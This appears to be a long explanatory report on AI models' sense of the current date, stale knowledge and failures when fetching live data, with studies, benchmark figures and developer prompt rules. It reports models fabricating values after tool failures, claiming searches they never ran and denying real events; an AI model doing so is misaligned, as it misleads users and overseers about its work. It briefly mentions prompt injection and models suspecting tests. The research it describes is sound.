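Nobody has established why Gemini behaves this way. One commenter on the post suggested it might be a side effect of training against prompt injection, in which text from a web page or document contains instructions meant to take control of the model. Training a model to distrust strange claims in its input could plausibly make it distrust real news as well. Frequent training on artificial tasks might have the same effect.

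The problem also arises outside questions about the news. A user of Antigravity, Google's coding tool, reported in *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future* that Gemini offered to add references to statements about a war. Every link it supplied led to a missing page. It then gave reasons for treating 2026 as the future. The Gemini website gave the same user several working links, possibly because it had access to search.

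### Reasoning from the conversation alone

In *What LLM models speculate about themselves when promtped to reason anthropically* (May 2026), sphelps asked several assistants to treat the conversation as their only evidence about the world since their training cutoff. The assistants had to say what they could infer, including the date, and how sure they were. "Anthropically" here means reasoning from one's own existence as an observer and does not refer to the company Anthropic.

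GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all gave the date as 9 May 2026, but none of them had to estimate it because it was in their system prompts.

The web version of Claude expressed high confidence that the prompt said 9 May, but somewhat less that this was the real date, because a test might use a frozen one. When asked what it would most like to check, it chose whether it was in the real world or in a test with an invented date and product list. GPT-5.5 chose to check whether it really was GPT-5.5 and not part of a fictional prompt. Both models raised the possibility of a test without rejecting the date. This handles the doubt better than Gemini 3's approach because the model can still use the most likely date.

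Claude also used its own existence as evidence. Its training had ended around January 2026, and the prompt described Claude Opus 4.7 as publicly available, so it inferred that the release had come after its training. This inference is the first step of the estimate based on *g*. The version of Claude in Anthropic's coding tool also subtracted its cutoff from the date in its prompt and concluded that about four months had passed.

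Gemini 3.1 Pro accepted a date more than 15 months after its published cutoff, and its response didn't mention fiction. The transcript doesn't include its reasoning, which may have contained the same doubts as Gemini 3 Pro's. One conversation per assistant is also too few to show how often each model reasons this way. To test properly whether models can estimate the date, researchers would need to remove it from the prompt and compare the models' guesses with the real date.

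### Dates that developers did not ask for

OpenAI automatically adds a system prompt that gives its models the current date, so they have much less to guess. Willison (2025), in *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, showed that a developer's own system prompt does not replace this one. When Willison's prompt told GPT-5 to speak French, the model still gave the correct date, 15 August 2025, in French.

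Adding the current date to the prompt helps most developers, who want their assistant to know what day it is, but it causes trouble for those who test a model on a fixed situation. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026) describes a developer building an assistant that reads search results from a particular day and chooses the next suitable date for an appointment. The test gives comparable results only if the model always treats that day as today.

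The developer told four models to behave as though it were 6 February 2026 and then asked for the date. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash gave 6 February. GPT-5 mini gave the real date, 12 February, citing the priority of OpenAI's system message over the developer's instruction. That prioritization was correct, but it meant the test measured how the model resolves conflicting instructions instead of how well it schedules appointments.

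Two conflicting dates can also show a model that a situation is artificial, and the model may then behave differently than it would with real users. The developer asked OpenAI to let people turn off the automatic date or replace it with their own. The option to replace it would let tests use a consistent false date while ordinary products keep the real one.

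## Does connecting a model to live data solve the problem?

A model connected to live data can correctly answer many requests for current figures that it would almost always get wrong from memory. It still makes mistakes, including some new kinds. *FinSearchComp* (Hu, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models and products in August 2025 on 244 such requests, including IBM's latest closing price and the day's exchange rate between the US dollar and the Thai baht. Six of the seven models without search got every one wrong, and the seventh got about 1% right. Search raised the scores of the four models tested both with and without it by an average of 41 percentage points.

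The table gives the percentage of correct answers for some of them. To count as correct, a share price had to match the official figure apart from rounding, while an exchange rate only had to fall in or near the day's range.

| Model or product | Global markets | Greater China |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4, web | 87.3 | 64.9 |
| GPT-5 Thinking, web | 76.9 | 60.4 |
| DouBao, web | 61.2 | 88.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 on YuanBao | 53.7 | 84.7 |
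| DeepSeek-R1 on DeepSeek's own site | 17.9 | 56.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API with Google Search | 42.5 | 28.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, API without search | 0.0 | 2.2 |
| Financial experts with search tools | 100 | 100 |

The experts' perfect score shows that the answers could be found. Both DeepSeek rows involve the same model, but YuanBao, a product of the Chinese company Tencent, connected it to a feed of financial data, while DeepSeek's own site relied on ordinary web search. Much of the difference between their scores therefore probably comes from the data source.

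To answer a request for a share price or a temperature, the model has to decide to look the figure up, write a tool call, receive the data, work out how old it is and report the result. If each of the five steps worked 95% of the time, independently of the others, the final answer would be right only 77% of the time (0.95⁵). Real failures aren't independent, but a chain of fairly reliable steps can still fail often.

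### Deciding to look

A search tool helps only if the model uses it when an answer may have changed. *FreshLLMs* (2023) introduced FreshQA, a set of 600 questions that Kirichenko and colleagues later used to test abstention. They include questions about slow-changing and fast-changing facts, and questions with false premises. The paper also describes a method that puts Google results into the prompt, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to search. This made answers considerably more accurate, though the improvement depended on the number and order of the results.

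*Will It Still Be True Tomorrow?* (Pletenev, Marina and colleagues, 2025) calls a question "evergreen" if its answer stays the same and "mutable" if it changes. Linguists labelled 4,757 questions this way, about 70% of them real queries to an AI chat assistant. The researchers gave 12 models ten labelled examples each and asked them to classify 1,270 other questions.

Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B scored about 0.87 at identifying evergreen questions, whose answers don't change over time. GPT-4.1 scored 0.81 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing scores 0.64. A small classifier trained for the task did best, at 0.91. The models' uncertainty about their answers was a much weaker indicator of whether a question was evergreen, with correlations from 0.17 to 0.35, so a product that searched only when the model seemed unsure would miss many outdated answers.

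The wording of a question doesn't always show that its answer can change. An older test set gives the number of teams in the Greek Super League as 18, but by 2025 there were 14.

Two categories are also too few for deciding how fresh an answer must be, since they group the size of a football league with a share price. *LiveSearch* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses finer labels for how often an answer should change, from daily to never. For 109 questions labelled daily, mostly about shares, funds and interest rates, it tested whether one day's correct answer would still be accepted the next day. On two consecutive days in September 2026, 61% and 62% of the old answers failed.

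Products with search don't always use it. In one failure that Hu and colleagues describe, a web product answered a question about Apple's 2021 cash flow from memory and got it wrong. Its reasoning included the phrase "Consulting Apple's 2021 10-K report", but it had not run any searches.

### Making the call

A tool call only works if the model stops writing after the request and waits for the result. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with software that did not enforce this pause. The tools simulated weather reports, calendars, medical records and a shop. A model could request the weather in Mumbai and then give a final answer with a temperature in the same output. The software accepted the answer and never ran the request.

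GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B never reported a result without running a tool. Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 38.5% of tasks, and Hermes 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, in 42.5%. These rates are minimums, because the rule for detecting such answers missed about a third of the ones a language-model judge flagged. Among the nine proprietary models, 469 runs ended without a tool call, and in 462 of them the model had written the tool request and the answer together.

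The rate therefore depends on the software as well as the model. Qwen2.5-14B ran tools in 61% of tasks with this software, but in 93.5% with its built-in format for tool calls. Software that makes the model stop after each request should prevent this particular error.

A call can also run without an error but fetch the wrong data. In another experiment, Gurram changed one detail of the first call after the model had written it, for example by replacing London with Manchester. When the altered call ran without an error, the share of wrong final answers rose from 26% to 71%. It was rare for a model to notice the mismatch and repeat the call correctly. These figures combine weather, calendar and medical tasks, and they don't measure how often models pick the wrong city by themselves.

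Evaluators who see only the final answer can easily miss such errors. Across all 1,085 pairs of runs, one with the change and one without, a strict check against the correct data showed that the change raised the error rate by 22 percentage points. A panel of three language models judged the same answers without that data and found an increase of only 2.5 points.

### Receiving the data

Even a correct tool call may return nothing useful. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, built a test of 1,024 requests covering eight types of failure and 16 kinds of internal system, including weather, sensors, flights and bank accounts. Each request asks for an exact value that only the tool can supply, and every retry returns the same faulty result. The main results cover one model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the 688 requests within the tool's stated purpose.

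The researchers counted a reply as dishonest if it gave a value without a warning or gave a false reason for refusing. When the system prompt told the model to base its answer on the tool's result, 14.1% of replies were dishonest, and almost all of those gave a value.

| What the tool returned | Reported status | Dishonest replies |
|---|---|---|
| "[REDACTED]" in place of the value | ok | 45.3% |
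| An unreadable value | ok | 23.3% |
| Outdated information or an unavailable value | ok | 18.6% |
| A response without the necessary field | ok | 14.0% |
| An empty result | ok | 8.1% |
| A response cut off before the value | ok | 3.5% |
| A server error | error | 0% |
| A timeout | error | 0% |

The model never misreported a failure that the tool had flagged. Its errors came when the status was "ok" and only the content showed that something was missing. The count includes some replies that would do little harm because they repeat an unreadable value, such as "#Zx!!", as the answer. An outdated reading is more dangerous because it looks normal.

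Three other models, tested under fewer conditions, showed the same general pattern. A larger Gemini model judged the replies, and one person checked 30 of its judgments.

In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four models 30 tasks involving files, databases and a local web server, and introduced nine kinds of fault. The models presented a wrong or unsupported value as fact in 17.3% of the 2,100 runs with faults. The rate was 38.3% when a tool returned only part of the data, compared with 15.3% when the system denied permission and 13.2% when it required a login.

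In one example, a model added up only half the rows of a table and gave the total revenue as $32,000 instead of $48,750. The researchers call this fabrication, but the model miscalculated from real data rather than inventing a figure. To test whether the content of the tool's response mattered, they changed only that content and kept the fault in the same place. Wrong values appeared in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned an empty result and 16.0% when it returned a plain denial.

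This seems to conflict with Sethi and colleagues, whose model handled cut-off responses well. In their test, the response ended before the requested value, so the gap was obvious, whereas the partial results in the other study could be mistaken for complete ones.

Kaynar and colleagues also looked at how often models retried a call that kept visibly failing. After three or more retries, 7.0% of runs ended in a wrong value, compared with 20.7% after one retry or none. Retrying may not explain the difference, since an obvious failure can prompt both more retries and an honest report. Even after three or more retries, only 10.9% of runs ended with the right value, and 82.2% ended without a result. When data arrived incomplete or malformed, models repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, so they seem to have rarely noticed a problem.

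### Empty results

An empty result can mean that nothing matched or that the service could not interpret the request. *SilentProbe* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a commercial service for finding people by job. A search for the seniority level "vp" at companies of a certain size returned 28,417 people. The same search with "vice_president" returned none, and the service reported success both times.

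Twelve models then searched by department. The service accepted at least 18 terms, but its documentation gave only one as an example. In all 88 attempts, the models chose a term that the service did not recognise.

The researchers also ran full conversations, 94 of which ended with an empty result. In 41% of these, the model told the user that no matches existed, and in 12% it made up a figure. One model answered that five to seven million engineers work at US companies, although its tool had returned nothing. The number probably came from its training data, but it looked like a search result to the user. That model gave such figures in eight conversations, which suggests it produced most of the 12%. In eleven conversations, the model tried again with a different term, but this never worked.

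Listing the accepted terms in the tool's machine-readable description reduced the failures from 88 of 88 to 0 of 89. In 355 calls to two other services, there were no empty results of this kind. One of those services used standard language codes such as "en", which the models already knew. Currency codes and the symbols of large companies are also widely known, so requests that use them are probably safer than a search for a small weather station by name. The researchers reached all these services through a company they are affiliated with, which they declare as a competing interest.

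### Checking the age of the data

A model connected to live data can still receive old figures. Some price feeds run behind the market, a search engine may return a copy of a page saved days earlier, and a page may give a "current price" without a time. Hu and colleagues ran their tests after the markets had closed, partly because some of the feeds they used for marking could lag. Their scores are therefore weak evidence of how well models report prices during trading hours.

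To answer one question in their test, about Walmart's current share price in late August 2025, the product had to check conflicting figures. Three search results from one website, all dated 27 August, gave the current price as $96.02, and an article from July gave about $95.67. A financial database gave $96.08, timed at 16:04:58 on 27 August, just after the New York market closed. The product correctly reported $96.08 as that day's closing price. Under the test's rules, $96.02 would have been wrong, even though a page from the same day gave it as the current price.

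More recent models still fail on harder requests of this kind. Wang and colleagues gave six models web search and asked for the latest market figures. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash got 76.7% right, Claude Opus 5 got 76.2%, GPT-6 Astra got 74.5% and Kimi K3 came last at 70.9%. The researchers had removed question types that five models all answered correctly in an earlier run, so models should do better when asked for an ordinary share price.

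When models answered wrongly, they had typically run several searches and compared two or three pages, but then chose a figure with the wrong date or definition. For a rarely traded Hong Kong share, the latest session is the last day it traded, but models reported a later day with no trades. For the yield on two-year Chinese government bonds, some gave 1.247% from a site that republishes other sources' data, instead of the official 1.2439%.

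The latest available figure can be months old. In mid-September 2026, the correct answer to a question about a Chinese deposit rate was 1.30%, with an as-of date of 15 January. A rule against using figures more than a day old would have excluded it. Even for US shares, the latest settled closing price on Monday 14 September came from the previous Friday. To judge whether a figure is stale, a model needs to know the figure's as-of date and roughly how often it changes.

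A product that answers a question correctly may get the same question wrong two days later. Wang and colleagues compared three models' answers to the same 85 questions on 14 and 16 September. Each model scored between 67% and 71% on both days, but got 54% to 58% of the questions right both times. The researchers left out 15 September because the tool for reading web pages was not working.

### Reporting the figure

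Models rarely warn users about doubtful data. Sethi and colleagues classified 5,111 replies to failed calls, and only one gave a value with a warning that it might be unreliable.

When a short instruction required the model to begin its reply with a line stating whether the retrieval had succeeded or failed, dishonest replies fell from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling the model to check the result, without giving it a way to declare failure, reduced them only to 6.5%.

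The researchers also examined nine toolkits that developers use to build such assistants. None of the standard prompts included an instruction for what to do when a tool fails. Adding one reduced dishonest replies by 52% to 78% in the three toolkits they tested. However, every request in the test had a faulty result, so the experiment can't show whether the instruction also makes models reject good data.

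Instructions are less useful when the model doesn't detect the fault. Kaynar and colleagues told their models to report when data was unavailable and never make up a value. The share of runs with wrong values fell from 17.3% to 13.7% overall, but rose from 38% to 40% when the data was partial.

Written reasoning seems to help here. Without it, the overall rate of wrong values rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. But Yin and colleagues found that reasoning made invention more common when models had no suitable tool. One plausible explanation is that reasoning helps when the model has a result to examine, and otherwise gives it more opportunity to make up an answer.

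Software can also compare the reply with the data. Kaynar and colleagues added a second model to supervise the first, and code that checked whether the reply's main figures appeared in the tools' output. This reduced wrong values to 10.8% of runs. With partial data the rate was still 32.1%, because a total calculated from half a table matches the rows the model received.

A cruder check can do more harm than good. Gurram tested a program that withheld any answer containing a number that no tool had returned. It blocked 62 answers from GPT-4o mini, but the model had gone wrong on only 24% of those tasks in a run without the check. The program blocked too many answers partly because it treated list numbers and parts of dates as figures.

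Neither financial test measures how reliably products give an as-of date. Hu and colleagues told their judge to check the numbers and ignore the dates, and Wang and colleagues scored only the final value.

### How large the remaining errors are

Scores that count only right and wrong answers don't show how much closer to the truth live data can bring a figure. The next table applies the square-root rule to a $200 share with 30% annual volatility. The last row is calculated as if the price moves only during trading hours, with 252 trading days a year of six and a half hours each.

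| Price given to the user | Typical error | On a price of $200 |
|---|---|---|
| Remembered from 16 months ago | 35% | $69 |
| From the previous trading day | 1.9% | $4 |
| From a feed that is 15 minutes late | 0.4% | $0.74 |

Choosing the wrong source can lead to errors that are just as small. The $96.02 on the web pages differed from Walmart's closing price by six cents, and the unofficial bond yield was off by about 0.003 percentage points. Either figure would be good enough for most people, though perhaps not for a trader.

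When a tool call fails or requests the wrong data, the model's answer can be wrong by any amount. It may report the temperature for the wrong city, or give a number from memory after a search returns nothing. The user may trust that figure more because the product appears to have looked it up. Most of the evidence on such failures comes from small or older models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, so the leading models of December 2026 may handle them better.

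Clear error messages help but don't fully solve the problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash reported every failure that came with an error message when it had one value to fetch and no other way to get it. In longer tasks set by Kaynar and colleagues, where models could look for the answer elsewhere, about one run in seven still ended in a wrong value after the system refused access.

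## What harm do outdated answers do?

Studies of this problem mostly count wrong answers and don't follow the people who relied on them. The evidence is strongest for news, where journalists have checked thousands of replies. The evidence on legal rights and technical work consists of a few test results and individual reports. The evidence on money, health and emergencies mostly shows a risk of harm.

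### News

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, ran the study *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025) with the BBC. In late May and early June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions from real audiences to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Each prompt asked the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers in 14 languages on accuracy, sourcing, context and two other criteria.

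In the study, 45% of answers had at least one significant problem, but many of these problems were unrelated to outdated information. Poor sourcing affected 31% of answers, largely because of Gemini's poor results. Significant accuracy problems affected 20%, or about 540 answers, with little difference between the assistants. Outdated information was one of the most common accuracy problems, but the 20% also includes invented details and altered quotations, so it is a rough upper limit on the share of answers that were seriously wrong because they were out of date.

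On 28 May 2025, ChatGPT named Francis as the current pope in a reply to the Finnish broadcaster Yle, although Francis had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Gemini and Copilot made the same mistake in replies to a Dutch broadcaster, even though Copilot's reply included the date of Francis's death. ChatGPT also named Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor and Jens Stoltenberg as head of NATO after both had left those posts. Asked who had won Portugal's legislative elections, Copilot gave the 2024 result, although the country had voted again a month before the question.

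Web search did not always prevent such errors. In May 2025, Gemini described Donald Trump's re-election as a possibility while citing a White House page that had the correct information.

Two of the questions are useful to compare because both ask for a single number. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of the roughly 90 answers about how many people died in the Myanmar earthquake had a significant problem, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had risen for weeks after the earthquake, so articles from different days gave different totals, while the number of host countries had stayed at three for years. The number of hosts is also better known, so the changing death toll may not explain the whole gap. But answers about other fast-moving stories, such as Trump's tariffs, were also among the worst.

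Public broadcasters compete with AI assistants for audiences, and the EBU wants regulators to act, so its journalists were not neutral judges. But mistakes such as naming the wrong pope are easy to verify. The instruction to use a broadcaster's own reporting may also have steered assistants towards old pages on its site.

At the time of the study, ChatGPT was running GPT-4o and Gemini was running Gemini 2.5 Flash, so newer models may do better. In the BBC's part of the research, significant accuracy problems fell from 31% of 362 answers in an earlier round to 25% of 237 answers, but this is only weak evidence of progress because chance could explain the difference.

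The EBU and its members are looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, according to *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, a page from DW, a German broadcaster that took part. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* still quoted the October 2025 results. It also cited a Reuters Institute survey in which 10% of respondents used chatbots for news, up from 7% a year earlier. In *One in five Britons now using AI to access news*, Ponsford (2026) reported a similar trend in Britain from a survey by Ofcom, the communications regulator.

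The British fact-checking charity Full Fact reported in August 2026 that it had found 39 major errors in five months of testing Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT. In one case, three models accepted an AI-generated picture of a damaged aircraft window as real. Nearly all the errors concerned fake pictures, mislabelled videos and false rumours, so the total is a poor guide to how often models give outdated answers.

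Google objected that Full Fact had used out-of-date Gemini models through a developer channel. OpenAI similarly said that testing through the API does not reproduce the usual ChatGPT experience. These objections limit what the test shows about the companies' own apps, but other businesses build products on the same APIs.

The harm from an outdated answer depends partly on what the person would otherwise have read, and the alternatives to chatbots make mistakes too. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, using false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse. The test concerned propaganda rather than outdated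 answers.

### Rights, money and health

Outdated answers about rules can affect people more directly than outdated news. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, the charity Full Fact asked leading models the same questions every day for ten weeks. It scored the replies to 22 questions, on subjects such as voter ID and asylum support, against five criteria, including whether the information was current. Many answers were accurate, but chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Such an answer could lead someone to miss a payment they are owed, though a test of models can't show how often that happens.

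An answer can misstate a rule without being outdated. Full Fact also found that several models presented rules from one part of the United Kingdom as if they applied everywhere. In the EBU study, Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law does not regulate it.

The same caution applies to errors that Which?, a British consumer organisation, found in its tests. Which?'s *Can you trust AI?* lists a mistake about the yearly allowance for ISAs, which are tax-free savings accounts. In a press release, Which? reported that ChatGPT had called travel insurance mandatory for visits to Schengen states, the European countries without routine checks at their shared borders, but the law doesn't require it of people who travel without a visa. Either error could come from an old rule, a rule for other people or invention.

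These were tests, so they do not show that anyone lost money. The risk from a stale price or rate depends on whether a later step corrects it. A stale share price often does little damage because a broker shows the live price before a trade.

An exchange rate on an invoice may go unchecked. Suppose a freelancer uses a chatbot's sixteen-month-old rate to bill the equivalent of $5,000 in another currency. For a currency pair with 8% annual volatility, the rate will typically be off by about 9%. If that leaves the freelancer underpaid, the shortfall will be more than $400, and both sides might miss the error.

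The EBU study includes one clearly outdated answer about health. When the BBC asked whether people should worry about bird flu, Copilot stated that a vaccine trial was under way in Oxford. Its source was a BBC article from 2006. The answer might falsely reassure someone, but it is unlikely to change what they do. An old dosage or a withdrawn drug warning could do much more harm.

In an emergency, information can become dangerously outdated within hours. The Myanmar answers suggest that assistants struggle with figures that change after a disaster, although a wrong death toll two months later endangers nobody. An assistant that relies on yesterday's evacuation order could tell someone to stay at home when the latest order covers their street. The EBU's results make such an answer plausible, but they don't show that one has led to an injury.

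### Technical work

A user in the forum thread *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024* wanted help with Active Directory, but the model kept attributing the problem to a wrong date. The user said people look for the cause because they don't immediately realise that the model has the date wrong.

The suggestion would have sounded sensible, since Active Directory logins can fail when two machines' clocks differ by more than a few minutes. This is one person's account, and it doesn't include how much time the mistake wasted.

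Another user in the thread shared a picture from a security camera, and the model responded that the year was wrong. Someone who believed such a reply might discard a correct record or reset a working clock.

Outdated knowledge of software can cause similar trouble. As described earlier, GPT-5.5 named GPT-4o, from May 2024, as the latest OpenAI model it knew of. A programmer who relied on that answer could build a new product on an outdated model.

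### Denying real events

A model with outdated knowledge may also reject true information. In the best-known example, Gemini 3 rejected Andrej Karpathy's statement that it was 2025. Karpathy knew the year and could laugh at the mistake, but people who ask about an event they only half remember are easier to mislead.

Broadcasters in the EBU study asked why NASA astronauts had been stuck in space. Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams had spent just over nine months on the International Space Station instead of the planned eight days because their spacecraft malfunctioned. Gemini told Yle that NASA astronauts had not been stuck in space and suggested the user might be thinking of a science-fiction film. It told the Portuguese broadcaster RTP that the idea was a misconception and listed misinformation as one possible reason for the user's confusion.

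Missing knowledge may explain this. The mission began in June 2024, the same month that Pęzik and colleagues measured the last drop in Gemini 2.5 Flash's knowledge. But the answer to RTP was right that no astronauts were stranded when it was given, so the model may have treated a question about the past as one about the present.

Full Fact recorded another denial while testing Grok on a claim about Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York. Grok first gave a false quotation from Mamdani. After Full Fact published its article, Grok corrected that error but claimed that Mamdani was not the mayor. Mamdani took office in January 2026, more than a year after the published knowledge cutoff of Grok 4, the model Full Fact tested. Outdated knowledge is a plausible cause, though Full Fact did not establish why Grok made the error.

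Denials can make people doubt sources that were right. Errors in AI answers can also reduce trust more directly, even in news sources that didn't make them. In BBC research cited by the EBU, 42% of adults said they would trust a news source less if an AI summary of the news contained errors.

### Why people miss outdated figures

Many people trust what AI systems tell them. In the BBC research, just over a third of British adults said they completely trusted AI to produce accurate summaries of information, and almost half of those under 35 did. Few users seem to check those answers. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reported that only one in four ChatGPT users say they click through to links.

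Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that the Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, found that people tend to follow incorrect automated advice because they overlook signs of error or consider the system's judgement better than their own.

These findings concern AI answers and automated advice in general. They don't measure how people react to a precise number without a date, but there are good reasons to think such numbers are especially hard to question.

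Someone who reads that Francis is pope may remember the news of his death, but few people know share prices or exchange rates well enough to notice a wrong one. A user who knows only that a share trades between $100 and $300 has no reason to doubt a price of $187.40, whether it is today's, last year's or invented. The exact cents may make the answer more convincing, because they suggest that the assistant has just looked the price up.

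A stale figure can also match the user's outdated memory. Someone who last checked the share price sixteen months ago may remember about $200. If the assistant also gives $200, the user may take the match as confirmation, although both figures come from the same period. An invented figure is less likely to match what the user remembers.

A date would give the user a reason to question the figure. Even someone who knows nothing about the company could see in December 2026 that "$200 in August 2025" is old.

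### Whether users should know better

AI companies can fairly reply that they already warn people. Which? notes that most of the tools it tested include a warning that they will make mistakes. Some errors are also easy to spot. Anyone who read Copilot's whole answer about the pope would have seen that Francis was dead, and anyone who opened its source on bird flu would have found an article almost twenty years old. It is reasonable to expect people to check an official source before transferring a large sum or taking a medicine.

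A general warning that appears under every reply doesn't help users judge whether a particular price is out of date. Users who get mostly good answers will probably learn to ignore it.

Assistants also refuse to answer so rarely that users get little reminder of the assistants' limits. They refused only 17 of the 3,113 questions in the full EBU dataset, or about 0.5%. The EBU cites NewsGuard's finding that chatbots declined to answer 31% of its questions about the news in August 2024 and none a year later, after they had adopted web search.

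Yle's staff described many of the links in answers as "ceremonial citations", which give the impression of thorough research but don't support the claims beside them. ChatGPT's statement that Francis was pope came with a link to the Wikipedia page about Yle, which has nothing to do with the papacy. A user who saw the link but didn't open it would have had more reason to trust the answer.

Users could catch these errors by checking every figure against an official source, but then they would have much less reason to ask an assistant. They need to know which figures to check, and many interfaces don't help them with that. Users usually have to guess whether the software has a live source, even though its developer knows.

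## How should an assistant answer a question about the present?

Developers can tell a model how to answer when it has no live source. Anthropic publishes much of what it tells Claude on this subject, and OpenAI publishes broader guidance for its models. No single way of answering suits every question, because some facts go out of date faster than others. A year-old temperature is useless, but whoever ran NATO a year ago probably still does.

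### What Anthropic tells Claude

At the end of its system prompt for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September 2026, Anthropic gives the model's reliable knowledge cutoff as the end of June 2026 (*System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1*, 2026). It tells Claude to answer as a "highly informed individual" from that month would when talking to someone from the current date, which software inserts into the prompt.

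An assistant is in much the same position as someone coming back from six months at a remote research station. That person would remember who led the government when they left but know that this might have changed, and they wouldn't quote the last share price they saw as today's.

The comparison works only if the model has the date and uses it, and models sometimes give old facts even when the prompt includes the right date. In Claude’s system prompt, the date appears once, a few lines from the end. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, points out that this position suits caching, in which software reuses its work on the unchanging text before the date.

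Under a more specific rule for current news, such as who holds an office, Claude should give its latest information, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search. This warning is weaker than an as-of date because the user can't tell whether the information is two months or two years old. Claude may mention June 2026 when relevant but doesn't have to.

Claude often can't know whether something happened after its training cutoff, and it should say so. Unless it can search, it should neither confirm nor deny a user's claims about that period. If a user says a minister resigned in October 2026, Claude shouldn't call the claim false, as Gemini 3 did with real news, or repeat it as established fact. It can still help on the assumption that the user is right.

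Taken literally, the rule is too cautious about events that were already scheduled. The 2026 World Cup was due to end in July. If an informed person from June were told that it is now December, they would accept that the tournament is over, though they couldn't name the winner.

Two further sentences cover specifics such as figures, names and web addresses. Claude should admit when it can't verify a figure it gives, such as a remembered price. If it has no real basis for a figure, it should say it doesn't know instead of inventing one. Both instructions require the model to tell remembered figures from guesses, and GPT-5 and several smaller models did this poorly in the tests by Qian and colleagues.

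A later prompt, the 9 November version in Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), has the same rules about outdated knowledge, with a cutoff of May 2026, but lacks the two sentences on figures. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.

### How the instructions have changed

In October 2025, Anthropic gave two models different instructions for answering questions about the present. It told Claude Haiku 4.5 to give its latest information, add that things might have changed, and mention that the user could turn on web search. It told Claude Sonnet 4.5 to search for current news without asking permission, and to take particular care over deaths, elections and appointments, where an old answer is wrong.

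The prompt for Sonnet 4.5 also warned against overconfident claims about whether search results are valid. Such a rule could have helped Gemini 3 when it dismissed accurate results from 2026 as simulated.

By February 2026, the prompt for Claude Sonnet 4.6 required a warning whenever Claude was "not absolutely certain" that something it remembered was true and relevant, according to Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026). Few memories meet that standard, so a model that followed the rule strictly would warn about almost everything. The July prompt for Claude Opus 5 dropped "absolutely", perhaps deliberately or perhaps as a side effect of shortening the passage.

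The April 2026 prompt for Claude Opus 4.7 dealt with the opposite mistake, in which a model declines to answer a question when it could have looked up the answer. Some tools are not loaded until the model looks for them, so Anthropic told the model to check for a suitable tool before claiming that it had no access to the user's location, calendar or other outside data.

These prompts apply to the Claude website and mobile apps. Anthropic's *System prompts* notes that they don't apply to the API, so a shop that builds its help assistant on Claude has to supply the date and the rules itself. Copying the paragraph wouldn't be enough, because customers can't follow advice to turn on web search in a product that doesn't have it. The shop would need to name a source they can open.

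### Adding facts by hand

The notice about export controls in the Claude Opus 5 prompt is an exception to the rule against confirming later events. The model's reliable knowledge ends in May 2026, and the events took place in June. Without the notice, Claude would have had to tell users that it didn't know whether its own developer had suspended two models.

Anthropic's *Invites système de Claude Opus 5* (2026) includes the notice in its 24 July prompt. The notice lists the suspension on 12 June, the end of the controls on 30 June and the return of access on 1 July, and links to a company statement. Anthropic also uses the notice to instruct Claude to confirm the events if asked, and to look for newer information when it can search.

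That last instruction is needed because a notice can go out of date too. Anthropic didn't date this one, so the model can't tell how old it is. In the same prompt, a passage about a system that redirects some questions from Claude Fable to Opus includes the remark "it's very recent!", which was still there on 9 November, three and a half months later.

Anthropic updates other parts of the prompt more carefully. On 30 October, the prompt listed Claude Fable 5.1 among the newest models, and on 9 November it listed Claude Fable 5.2. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* gives the same up-to-date list to a model whose reliable knowledge ends in January 2026. This should prevent mistakes like GPT-5.5's outdated answer about OpenAI's latest model.

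Developers sometimes include facts in a prompt that the model should already know. The October 2025 prompts gave the result of the November 2024 US presidential election, although both models' reliable knowledge ran to the end of January 2025. One plausible reason is that the training data still contained far more text from before the election than from after it.

### OpenAI's Model Spec

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Unlike Anthropic's published prompts, it also covers models that developers access through the API, according to the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025).

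OpenAI's Model Spec ranks its rules by who can override them. In the February 2025 version, according to *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, "Do not lie" and the rule against factual errors were user-level, so a user could explicitly override them. "Express uncertainty" was only a guideline, a weaker default that context could override implicitly. A user who asks for "just the number" might therefore receive an old price without a warning. Presenting that price as live would still break the user-level rules.

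OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec on 29 October 2026 around five values, including honesty and transparency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), this value includes being truthful about what a model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about. A model that claimed to have checked a price without running a search would be untruthful about what it did, even if the price was right.

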